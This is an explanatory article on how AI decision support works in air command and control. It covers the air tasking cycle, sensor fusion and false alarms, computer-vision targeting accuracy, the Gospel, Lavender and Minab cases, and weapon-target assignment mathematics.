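# Artificial intelligence in air command and control: what decision support can and cannot do for commanders

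## How an air headquarters makes decisions, and what decision support means

Air command and control means directing military aircraft, and the radars, tankers and missile batteries that work with them, to achieve a commander's purpose. Most of this work happens on the ground, in a headquarters whose staff decide each day which targets to attack, with which aircraft, by what route and at what risk. Air forces now test or use artificial intelligence to sort sensor data, propose targets, build the air plan, suggest courses of action (possible ways to accomplish a task) and draft staff papers. Most of these tools count as decision support, meaning software that informs, ranks or recommends while a person remains responsible for the decision.

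NATO defines command and control (C2) as the authority and direction that a commander exercises over the forces under his or her command to carry out a mission. Van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues note in *AI in Military C2-Systems* that academic critics find this definition circular, and they cite a 1999 alternative that defines the two terms separately. In that alternative, McCann and Pigeau define command as the "creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish a mission" and control as the structures and processes that command devises to manage risk. Most of what software does in an air headquarters is control in this sense.

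### The air commander and the headquarters

In a NATO operation, a joint force commander has overall charge, with subordinate commanders for the land, maritime, air, special forces and logistics components. The air commander usually comes from whichever component has most of the aircraft and the means to direct them, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Air Power* (2022), a doctrine publication that describes planning steps common to Britain, NATO and the United States. An operation has a single air commander because aircraft are scarce. The same aircraft could support troops in combat or hit a command post far behind the front, and if every user of air power held a few, nobody could mass them quickly.

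The air commander's headquarters is the Joint Force Air Component, or JFAC. It writes the overall air plan, which sets out objectives in order of priority and the phases of the campaign. It recommends to the joint commander how to share the air effort among the lines of operation, a step called apportionment. It then assigns and tasks the aircraft accordingly, oversees the flying and evaluates the results. In most operations the air commander also controls the airspace and runs air and missile defence.

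Most JFACs split the work among five divisions: strategy; combat plans (the detailed plans for coming days); combat operations (today's flying); intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; and combat support. In 2022 only seven NATO members could field such a headquarters from their own forces: Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United States.

An air headquarters' main product is the air tasking order (ATO), which sets out what each unit must fly, when and where. Meeuwissen (2025), in *Navigating the Realm of Artificial Intelligence in AirC2, Education, Training, Exercise, and Evaluation*, lists the daily documents that go with it. An airspace control order reserves blocks of sky for particular users, special instructions contain the rules and procedures that apply across missions, and a data link order sets up the networks over which aircraft exchange tracks and messages.

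### One target through the tasking cycle

The headquarters produces each ATO through a repeating process called the air tasking cycle. Suppose, for example, that an enemy armoured force gets its fuel from a depot well behind the front.

The cycle begins with guidance. The joint commander wants the armoured advance slowed within the week. The air commander discusses this with the joint commander, consults the overall air plan and issues an air operations directive, which in effect sets out that plan as it stands for one tasking period. The directive may give priority to the enemy's fuel supply without yet naming the depot.

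The next step is target development. The land component nominates the depot, and other components nominate bridges, radars and ammunition stores. Staff screen the nominations and rank them. Many sound targets rank too low to be attacked on a given day because there are too few aircraft to attack them all.

If the depot passes the screening, targeting staff choose weapons for it based on the desired effect. Burning the storage tanks takes a different load from wrecking the pumps. A separate team then builds the master air operations plan, matching the available aircraft to the prioritised targets and allocating sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) to each task. A well-defended depot may call for a composite air operation, or COMAO, in which strike aircraft, escorting fighters, jammers and tankers fly to a shared timetable against the same objective.

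Staff then turn the directive, the target worksheets, the master plan and the airspace plan into the ATO, which normally covers 24 hours. The leader of the depot mission learns from it what the task is and where, what support to expect or give, and which constraints or freedoms apply.

On the day of the mission, staff on the headquarters' operations floor watch its progress and revise the plan if, for example, an air defence battery has moved overnight or a tanker has broken down. They issue changes on the air commander's authority.

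Assessment completes the cycle, and it is slow. According to the US Air Force doctrine text *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016), assessing a single ATO usually takes many days because data arrive late and from many sources. By the time the staff know whether the armour has run short of fuel, they have planned several more days of attacks. A headquarters is therefore working on at least five ATOs at any moment: one under assessment, one in execution, one in production, one in detailed planning and one for which objectives and guidance are being set.

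### Why it takes about 72 hours

The usual figure for the cycle is 72 hours, but air forces measure it from different points. The UK Ministry of Defence counts from the joint commander's guidance to the end of the execution period, which covers 48 hours of detailed planning and a 24-hour flying day. In the US Air Force text, detailed planning begins 72 hours before execution, so the flying day ends at hour 96. The same text gives a range of 44 to 96 hours for the process that develops the order. A claim that a tool "cuts the 72-hour cycle" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which period is meant.

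Staff work fills part of this time. The rest is needed for physical reasons, which US doctrine sums up as time and distance. Ground crews have to prepare aircraft, aircrews have to plan their missions, and some then have to fly in from distant airfields. Commanders also need to anticipate tasks early enough to have aircraft and crews ready for them. Some long-range aircraft take off before the headquarters publishes the order covering their attack, so their crews work from the latest draft.

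Meeuwissen, a Belgian air force officer who had served as a planner in one of NATO's air operations centres, argues that software could speed up the evaluation of changing enemy positions and threat levels, and take over the copying of data between incompatible systems, which staff now do by hand. But a significant reason for the timeline is to give planners the lead time and predictability to think several days ahead about munitions, aircraft and surges in flying, and he judges that AI cannot speed up that part. In the German exercise Kalkar Sky in 2022, an experimental agent produced a limited air plan within 30 seconds. Had the plan been real, trucks or transport aircraft would still have had to bring the bombs to the right base for armourers to load.

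Neither doctrine separates the hours of staff work from the hours of physical preparation, and the split must vary a good deal. A raid that depends on tankers from another country needs far more notice than aircraft on alert at a base with full magazines. Headquarters can shorten the cycle when they must, though the UK Ministry of Defence warns that they may then use their aircraft less efficiently. Faster planning software might reduce that loss of efficiency. It might also let the staff begin later, with fresher intelligence, or compare several plans in the time it now takes to produce one. These gains seem more realistic than cutting the whole force's cycle to a few hours.

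### Battle management and mission command

A newly discovered target does not have to wait three days. The US Air Force says aircraft can strike within minutes of the information becoming available, through what it calls dynamic targeting. The steps are to find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a response, engage and assess. These are the same steps as in any targeting, but they take far less time. Dynamic targeting works because the tasking cycle has already put armed aircraft, tankers and sensors within reach, though somebody then has to redirect them.

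Battle management is the minute-by-minute direction of aircraft and weapons while crews carry out the plan. *Command & Control and Air Battle Management*, from NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, describes the content of battle management as the "who, what, when and where" of air activities across the area of operations. The people who do it work on the headquarters' operations floor, in ground-based control and reporting centres, on air defence ships and aboard radar aircraft such as AWACS.

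A planner has a day or two to match the whole force to the whole target list, while a battle manager has perhaps a few minutes, an incomplete picture and a handful of aircraft already burning fuel. Software that does well at planning may therefore be of little use in battle management. The US Air Force has been testing AI tools for battle managers separately, in the DASH experiments that began in 2025.

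Air forces use the principle of mission command to decide who may make which of these decisions. A commander states the purpose and provides the resources, and subordinates choose the method. In the British account, the ATO covers a mission's ends and means and leaves the tactics to the mission leader. Britain therefore prefers centralised control and decentralised execution for air forces. One commander allocates the scarce aircraft, and people nearer the action decide how to use them, because no single person can follow everything at once and an enemy may cut communications.

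Since 2021, American air doctrine has called for centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. Under centralised command, the commander keeps responsibility for the whole operation. Distributed control lets subordinate or dispersed headquarters take over planning and coordination, for instance when an attack has isolated the main operations centre. Decentralised execution leaves tactical decisions to the units that fly the missions.

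The UK Ministry of Defence illustrates the opposite arrangement, centralised execution, with a case from October 2001. The operators of an American drone had located the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, in a convoy of cars. Neither they nor the fleet commander in Bahrain had the authority to order a strike, so the request went to US Central Command in Florida, and Omar escaped during the delay. Centralised execution can still be right when the stakes are very high, as the ministry acknowledges. But the case is relevant to claims about speed, because the delay came from seeking permission after the operators had already located him.

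### The software that NATO already uses

Air planners used software long before the current interest in AI. NATO's main tool is Integrated Command and Control (ICC), which Meeuwissen describes as decades old and still receiving updates. Staff use it for the planning cycle, battle management and reporting. They still have to interpret and assess the data themselves at several points when producing an ATO, and under time pressure they make mistakes or leave some options unexamined. In 2025 Meeuwissen listed the Air Command and Control System (ACCS), which has the same functions, as still under procurement.

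NATO has since started another programme. *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards* (2026), from the alliance's communications and information agency (NCIA), announces contracts with Anduril, Palantir and Athea, signed on 7 July, for the first phase of what it calls enhanced air command and control. Each company will install its product in NATO environments for evaluation against operational requirements and realistic missions. The three will then submit final offers, and NATO will select one. The announcement doesn't mention ICC or ACCS or give a date for retiring either, so we can say only that ICC was the working tool in 2025 and that NATO had not chosen the new platform by July 2026.

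Any AI tool has to fit into this mixture. Not every ally uses ICC or ACCS, and according to NCIA's *Annual Report 2025*, the agency connected 12 air C2 systems in two interoperability tests that year. Some of the equipment is also old. The deployable infrastructure of one NATO air control unit reaches the end of its life in 2026, and the agency has begun delivering an interim fix.

### Four kinds of AI

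"Artificial intelligence" covers several techniques that go wrong in different ways, and four of them matter in an air headquarters.

Optimisation is the oldest of these methods, and some people would not call it AI. A person writes down a quantity to maximise, such as the total value of the targets destroyed, and constraints such as fuel, weapons and tanker capacity. The program searches for the assignment of aircraft to targets that scores highest within those constraints. It needs no training data. The quality of its answer depends on how well the formula and constraints describe the real problem, and the resulting plan may break any constraint that was left out.

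A learned classifier sorts things into categories. Engineers train it on examples with known labels, such as thousands of images with and without missile launchers, and it then assigns a label and a score to each new image. It may mislabel objects unlike its training examples, including those an enemy has disguised to fool it, even when the score is high.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. It tries an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. After many thousands of simulated missions, it may have a good policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Whether the policy works outside the simulator depends on how closely the simulated enemy, weather and weapons resemble the real ones, and on whether the reward matched what the commander wanted.

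Language models are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to summarise reports, answer questions and draft orders. Van Rijn and colleagues expect them to suggest courses of action and to combine text, images and sensor data for the staff, though this expectation is not based on measurements. Language models are known to produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones.

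The same overview lists obstacles that mostly affect the three kinds that learn from data: small samples, inconsistent records, cluttered surroundings and an adversary who tries to deceive. Wars between well-equipped air forces are rare, so there is little real data to train on.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

To say what a tool does in the chain from sensor to weapon, many writers use a scheme from research on human factors. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four kinds of function that a machine can take over. In the case of the fuel depot they look like this:

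| Stage | What has to happen | What software might do |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collect images, radar tracks and reports | Steer a sensor, filter incoming reports |
| Analysing information | Establish that the depot is in use and well defended | Identify objects, combine sources, predict movements |
| Selecting a decision | Choose whether to attack, with what and when | Rank targets, propose a plan |
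| Carrying out the decision | Issue the order, fly the mission, release the weapon | Transmit orders, guide the weapon |

Each function can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A headquarters might hand nearly all of the first two to machines and keep the third for people. The scheme was meant to help designers decide what to automate and how much. It came with a warning that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An officer who used to build plans and now checks a machine's plans has a different job, which may call for different skills.

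Decision support works in the first three stages but does not commit to action. An autonomous weapon combines all four stages because, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A guided bomb that steers itself to coordinates chosen by a person automates much of the last stage, but it is not an autonomous weapon in this sense. A program that ranks targets has no weapon attached, but it can still influence who dies. Calling the program decision support settles who is responsible for the decision, but it does not show that the program's recommendations are good.

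With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each action, while with a human "on the loop", the system acts under the supervision of a person who can intervene. If the person does nothing, an attack does not take place in the first case but goes ahead in the second. These arrangements correspond to two neighbouring steps on the ten-point scale that Parasuraman and colleagues use. At one step, the machine acts if the human approves. At the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto the action, then acts if there is no veto.

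Usage varies, however. Verney and Vinçotte (2021), in *Human-On-the-Loop*, use "in the loop" only when a person remains in charge of both developing the options and choosing among them. By that standard, a commander who picks from a machine's list of plans is partly outside the loop, although most people would call this ordinary human approval. They add a third position, out of the loop, where software develops and executes a solution alone. They would limit it to defined exceptions such as missile defence, where events move too fast for sound human judgement.

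They argue mainly that the choice depends on tempo. Approving each step suits a well-staffed headquarters with time to think, which roughly describes the tasking cycle. Supervision with a veto suits a fighter cockpit, to which they would like to delegate much more battle management. Both are retired French air force officers who work for Airbus on a future combat air system, so their employer stands to gain from such a change. They see no evident ethical problem in supervision with a veto, provided that the AI is trusted and reliable. That condition matters most, because a veto protects people only if the pilot can recognise a bad recommendation in the few seconds available.

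## Building the air picture and proposing targets

The air picture is a shared display of the position, course and identity of each object in the air. For targeting, staff keep a similar picture of the ground. Sensor data go through several steps before either picture reaches a commander, and each step relies on inferences from the previous one. Machine-learning models now do part of this work.

### From radar returns to a track

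A radar sends out pulses and measures the echoes. Aircraft return echoes, but so do hills, rain, birds and wind turbines, and the receiver adds noise. The software therefore keeps only returns above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold reveals small aircraft that a higher one would miss, but it also lets through a lot of clutter. A learned model can help by recognising and removing the typical patterns of rain or turbine blades, but it cannot detect an aircraft that returned no echo because it was behind a ridge.

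Each surviving return gives a position at one moment. A track is the continuing record of one object's position, course and speed. The software predicts where each known object should be at the next sweep, looks for a return near that point and corrects the track with a weighted average of the prediction and the measurement. Most systems use some version of the Kalman filter, a method from 1960 that involves no machine learning. When two aircraft cross or fly close together, either return could belong to either track, and the software may assign them the wrong way round. A model trained on past flights can predict turns better than a method that assumes straight flight, but because it has learned how aircraft usually move, it will do worst against a pilot who tries something new.

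Fusion combines the measurements of several sensors. Suppose one radar places an aircraft 40.0 km east of a reference point, with a typical error of 300 metres, and a second places it at 40.4 km, with a typical error of 100 metres. The standard method weights each measurement by the inverse of its squared error, so the second radar counts nine times as much as the first. The fused position is 40.36 km, and the typical error falls to about 95 metres. This small gain depends on the errors being independent and on the exact position and orientation of both radars being known. If the second radar is badly aligned, the fused track will be wrong, but the software will still report an error of 95 metres. With a larger misalignment, the software may show two aircraft where there is one.

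### Giving the track an identity

Military aircraft carry identification friend or foe transponders, which reply to a coded radio signal. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong codes, and civil aircraft do not have the military codes. Staff also check the track against flight plans, air corridors, the place of take-off and any radar signals the aircraft emits. A machine-learning model can combine these clues into one score, and it may be able to estimate the type of aircraft from the details of its radar echo.

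A decision support system cannot observe intent. An aircraft that turns towards a warship and descends may be attacking it or approaching an airport on the coast behind the ship. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) separates predictions based on physical laws from those that involve people, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. A computer can work out where a ballistic missile will land, but the paper argues that no system can fully remove uncertainty about what the enemy will do next.

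Crews also mistake civilian aircraft for threats without any AI. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people, an error that later investigations attributed to overwhelmed personnel (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending. Software that clearly showed the captain the altitude trend might have helped by correcting that error, which is a more modest task than inferring the pilot's intent.

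### Why most alerts can be false

Hostile aircraft are usually a small share of everything in the sky, and this has a large effect on what an alert means. Take 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. A classifier catches 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 9 correct alerts and misses one hostile aircraft. Of the 990 harmless tracks it flags 49.5 on average, so the operator gets about 58 alerts, and only about 15% of them are hostile:

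(0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

The classifier is not faulty. On a test set in which half the tracks were hostile, about 95% of its alerts would be correct. A supplier could truthfully report that figure, but on a quiet night, when few tracks are hostile, most alerts would still be false. The table shows how the share of correct alerts changes with the conditions.

| Conditions | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are hostile |
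|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hostile in 1,000 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Same, but the classifier catches all 10 | 10 | 49.5 | 17% |
| Same as the first row, but it flags only 1% of harmless tracks | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 100 hostile in 1,000, as in a large raid | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 hostile, and a second, independent check with the same error rates must agree | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |

When hostile aircraft are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few hostile aircraft. Adding a second check helps most, though it raises the share of hostile aircraft missed from about one in ten to about two in ten. But the checks have to be independent. Two models trained on the same images will tend to make the same mistakes, and an operator who knows the first model's result is not fully independent of it either.

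### Decoys, jamming and false tracks

The calculation assumes that nobody is trying to fool the sensors. Suppose the enemy adds 40 decoys that look exactly like hostile aircraft to the classifier. The classifier flags 36 of them, so the operator now has about 94 alerts, and fewer than one in ten is a real attacker. The US Air Force has such a decoy, a small unmanned aircraft that imitates the radar echo of a much larger one. Ground decoys can be made from cheaper materials. *The Washington Post* reported in 2022 that wooden Ukrainian copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles.

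Jamming works on an earlier step. A noise jammer floods the radar's frequency so that real echoes no longer stand out, which leaves a gap in the picture. Operators can usually see that they are being jammed this way, but deceptive jamming is harder to notice. The jammer records the radar's pulse and sends it back after a short delay, so the radar registers an object farther away than the jammer. By gradually changing the delay from pulse to pulse, the jammer can make this object appear to fly at a believable speed. The tracking software then accepts the false object as it would a real one, because each return appears close to the predicted position.

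False satellite navigation signals cause errors during fusion, when tracks from different sensors are combined. An aircraft that has the wrong position for itself will report everything it sees in the wrong place, so its tracks will no longer match those from other sensors. Brett Markham, deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US armed forces, told Congress in March 2026 that several countries are developing the means to jam or imitate these signals. His testimony, *National Security Space Programs* (Markham, 2026), treats this as a threat to both military and civilian users.

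Fusion is also the best defence against deception, because the enemy has to fool every sensor at once. A wooden launcher may look real in a photograph but not in an infrared image, because it has no warm engine. This helps operators only if the second sensor is in the right place and the software shows them that the two images conflict. A system that averages the two scores into one number may hide the conflict. Deception can also cause a longer-term problem. Probasco and colleagues list it among the things that skew the data military models depend on. A model that learns from old images in which analysts mistook decoys for launchers will learn to make the same mistake.

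### From an image to a vetted target

Most ground targets first appear in images, where a computer-vision model, a classifier trained on pictures, marks objects. The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, which describes NGA's work, calls each mark a detection. Many staffs see these detections through the Maven Smart System, an American platform that draws a yellow box around each potential target.

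A detected object must go through several steps before it becomes a target. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised the whole sequence, from detection to firing, in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. The soldiers find potential targets, identify and locate them, filter out those that are not lawful and valid, rank the rest, assign them to units and fire. Software can help with each step. For the enemy fuel depot in the previous section, a vision model might count the storage tanks and lorries, and another program might detect that traffic has doubled in a week. Together they could put the depot near the top of a list of proposed targets.

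Neither program can determine what the depot is for. The tanks may be empty, or they may supply the town's hospital rather than the armoured force. A photograph shows a building's shape and surroundings, but its current use often leaves only indirect traces, such as a playground, a new entrance or when people come and go. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed NGA in 2025, said that to tell combatants from non-combatants "you need to have layers", meaning other kinds of data besides the image (Defense One, 2025).

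People should then check the proposal in two steps, which American doctrine calls vetting and validation. During vetting, intelligence staff examine whether the information behind the proposal is accurate and current. During validation, the commander's staff confirm that the target serves the operation's objectives and that the law and the rules of engagement permit an attack on it. A language model could collect the evidence for both steps and point out contradictions, but it would miss any recent facts that nobody had entered in the records it can reach.

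### How accurate military computer vision is

Few armed forces publish error rates, and most of the public figures concern Project Maven, the programme the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply AI to drone video. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into the first combat trials. But in early use in Somalia, more than half of the detections were wrong and special operators at first disconnected the software, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The two accounts may describe different versions of the software or different places. Both could also be true of a single model, because accuracy on a set of test images is a different measure from the share of alerts that are correct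 over a mostly empty landscape.

The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts dates from 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps 84% of the time, in tests reported by Bloomberg and summarised in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Maven's training images came largely from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, cites models whose success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against thick green jungle than against dusty ground. In Ukraine the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. One algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and few armies have that many for each season in the place where they will next fight.

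Vision models have improved since these numbers were collected, but the newer official figures cover use and speed, not accuracy. Markham told Congress that NGA's Maven programme had more than 30,000 active users and that, according to the combatant commands, it had cut the time needed to detect an object of interest by as much as 80% in some cases. He gave no error rate. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that NGA has drawn up criteria for judging the accuracy and reliability of such models. Even so, the 2024 test appears to remain the latest public comparison between Maven and human analysts. Today's models probably do better than 60%, but outsiders cannot tell by how much, or whether the performance gap between desert and jungle has closed.

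CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* argues that the platform can speed up targeting without reducing analytical rigour, because people still validate the labels. It bases this claim on the system's design and gives no before-and-after error counts to support it. People and machines may well do better together than apart if they miss different things. Kraus describes an early raid in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

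*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, examined the early use of such tools in Somalia and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after the tools were introduced. The White House also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the timing does not prove that the software was to blame, but it does put the burden of proof on those who claim a benefit.

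### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel provides the first well-documented case of AI-assisted target selection on a large scale. Its Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), said in 2023 that the IDF used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 in one day during the war of May 2021. In November 2023 the IDF described the Gospel on its website as a tool for producing targets quickly. It said the software gives a researcher a recommendation that is meant to match what a person would identify.

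In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, a system that proposes people as targets, in the Israeli-Palestinian *+972 Magazine*. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it gave almost every resident of Gaza a score for the likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, based on signs such as frequent changes of phone or membership of a messaging group with a known militant. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that the system was right about 90% of the time, and the army then approved wide use of its lists. Some officers said that they then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

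If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had been marked wrongly. Some errors came from the clues themselves, because police officers and civil defence workers may communicate much as militants do, and a phone can pass to a relative. The training labels were another source of error. One of Abraham's sources said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. A model trained on those labels would mark similar people as militants, and they would pass as correct detections in any check against the same labels.

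The IDF rejects this account. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two sides agree that software organised information about suspected militants and that people approved the strikes. They disagree about how much examination took place before approval, and no independent investigator has had access to the records that could settle this. The officers also said they were allowed to accept many civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants. Commanders set those limits, and a more accurate Lavender would not have changed them.

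### Iran and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American staff used Maven, which by then included Anthropic's language model, Claude. In March *The Washington Post* reported that the system was generating and ranking targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sort information, and said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

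By the end of the first month, strikes had hit 13,000 targets. O'Connor writes that Cooper reportedly told Washington in July that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. The war continued, and Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

On the first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry. They described smaller failures that accumulated.

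The oldest of these was in the data. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and American records still classified it as a military site. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis, according to which a wall had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. A 2018 satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

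Maven received the site, along with many others, with its old classification, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Much of the work of preparing such lists, which used to take staff hours, now took several minutes. The site's classification was already wrong when the program ranked it, and nothing in the public record indicates that a vision model mistook the school for a barracks or that software chose to attack it. If the officials are right, the program still contributed to the result in two ways. It left less time for someone to recheck the site, and it did not flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although some staff at Central Command expected it to. The reporters could not establish where this expectation came from.

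People had removed other safeguards. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, though such reviews had become routine. Vetting was optional, and it is unclear whether anyone ordered it. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

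Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A senior US official said that the United States does not target civilians. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Pentagon officials planned in October to hold back their own report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, while maintaining that the inquiry was still under way. They had not released the report by 26 November.

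Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or how often they raise false alarms. Such a check might have caught the error at Minab, because the evidence was visible in commercial satellite images. It would have been less likely to detect a school that had moved into an unmarked office building the month before. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

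## Building the air plan: matching aircraft and weapons to targets

Once staff have vetted and ranked the targets, they decide which aircraft and weapons to send against each one. American headquarters call the result the master air attack plan. Two shifts of planners take 24 hours to build it, largely by hand, according to *Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a 2021 technical study from RAND, a research institute that works for the US Air Force. Much of the job is arithmetic, which software does quickly, but the plan's quality depends mostly on the numbers people enter and on what the software's model leaves out.

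### The assignment formula

Mathematicians have studied the core of this job since the 1950s as the weapon-target assignment problem. Alan Manne's early paper on it is still a standard reference, for instance in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which uses a language model to reassign weapons as the situation changes. In its basic form, the task is to

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

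The index j numbers the targets and i the types of weapon. Vⱼ is the value of destroying target j, on whatever scale the staff have chosen. pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type i destroys target j. The program chooses xᵢⱼ, the number of weapons of type i to send against target j. Each xᵢⱼ must be zero or a positive whole number, and the plan cannot use more weapons of any type than the force has. Σ means "add up over all targets" and Π means "multiply over all weapon types".

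If a weapon destroys a target with probability p, the target survives it with probability 1 − p. If weapons succeed or fail independently, the probability that the target survives several is the product of its probabilities of surviving each one. Multiplying that product by the target's value gives its expected surviving value, and the program searches for the allocation that minimizes the total across all targets.

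Suppose that target A, a fuel depot, is worth 10 and target B, a bridge, is worth 6. The force has three identical weapons, each of which destroys A with probability 0.7 or B with probability 0.6. Assigning two weapons to A and one to B leaves an expected surviving value of 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9 for A and 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 for B, a total of 3.3. The table compares this with the other ways to divide the weapons, both in clear weather and in cloud that cuts each weapon's probability of destroying A to 0.1.

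| Weapons on A and B | Expected value left, clear | Expected value left, cloud over A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 6.27 | 13.29 |
| 2 and 1 | **3.30** | 10.50 |
| 1 and 2 | 3.96 | **9.96** |
| 0 and 3 | 10.38 | 10.38 |

If the program's inputs don't account for the cloud, it will still recommend two weapons on A and one on B. That plan leaves 10.5, about 5% more than the 9.96 left by the best split. The prediction is much further off, because the commander expected to destroy about four fifths of the total value and will destroy about a third. A commander who had known this might have waited a day or asked for weapons that can find their target through cloud, but neither option was in the program's list of splits. Weather also caused errors in DASH 2, one of the US Air Force's experiments with battle managers.

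Entering an average probability does not fully solve the problem. With an even chance of cloud, each weapon has a 0.4 chance against A on average, and the formula gives 6.0 for the two-and-one plan. The correct figure is 6.9, the average of 3.3 and 10.5. The formula is too optimistic because it treats the two weapons aimed at A as independent, although the same cloud would hamper both.

Staff can also do better by holding one weapon back. If they send one weapon against each target, look at the results and then use the third, the expected value left in clear weather falls from 3.3 to about 2.3. This dynamic version of the problem needs a reliable assessment within minutes, so it suits battle management better than a daily plan whose results may take days to assess.

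### Why large cases are hard

Three identical weapons can be divided between two targets in only four ways. If there are 20 different weapons and each can go to any of 20 targets, there are 20²⁰ possible assignments, or about 10²⁶. A computer that checked a billion a second would need more than three billion years to check them all. In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that weapon allocation is NP-complete, a result that underlies later work such as *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019). In practice, no known method is guaranteed to find the best answer in every case without computing time growing explosively as the cases get larger. Not every large case is hard, though, and solvers often finish much sooner than the worst case suggests.

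The simplest shortcut is the greedy method, which repeatedly makes the assignment that gains the most. In the clear-weather example, the first weapon goes to A, for a gain of 7. The next would gain 3.6 against B but only 2.1 against A, so it goes to B, and the last goes to A. The result is the best plan, which the greedy method always finds in the basic problem when the weapons are identical.

When the weapons differ, the greedy method, which makes the best single match first, can go badly wrong. Suppose there are two targets, a radar and a bunker, each worth 10 points, and two bombs. The penetrating bomb destroys the radar with probability 0.9 and the bunker with probability 0.8, while the ordinary bomb destroys the radar with probability 0.8 and the bunker with probability only 0.1. The greedy method assigns the penetrating bomb to the radar, which leaves only the ordinary bomb for the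 bunker. On average, this plan leaves 10 of the 20 points intact, while swapping the bombs would leave 4.

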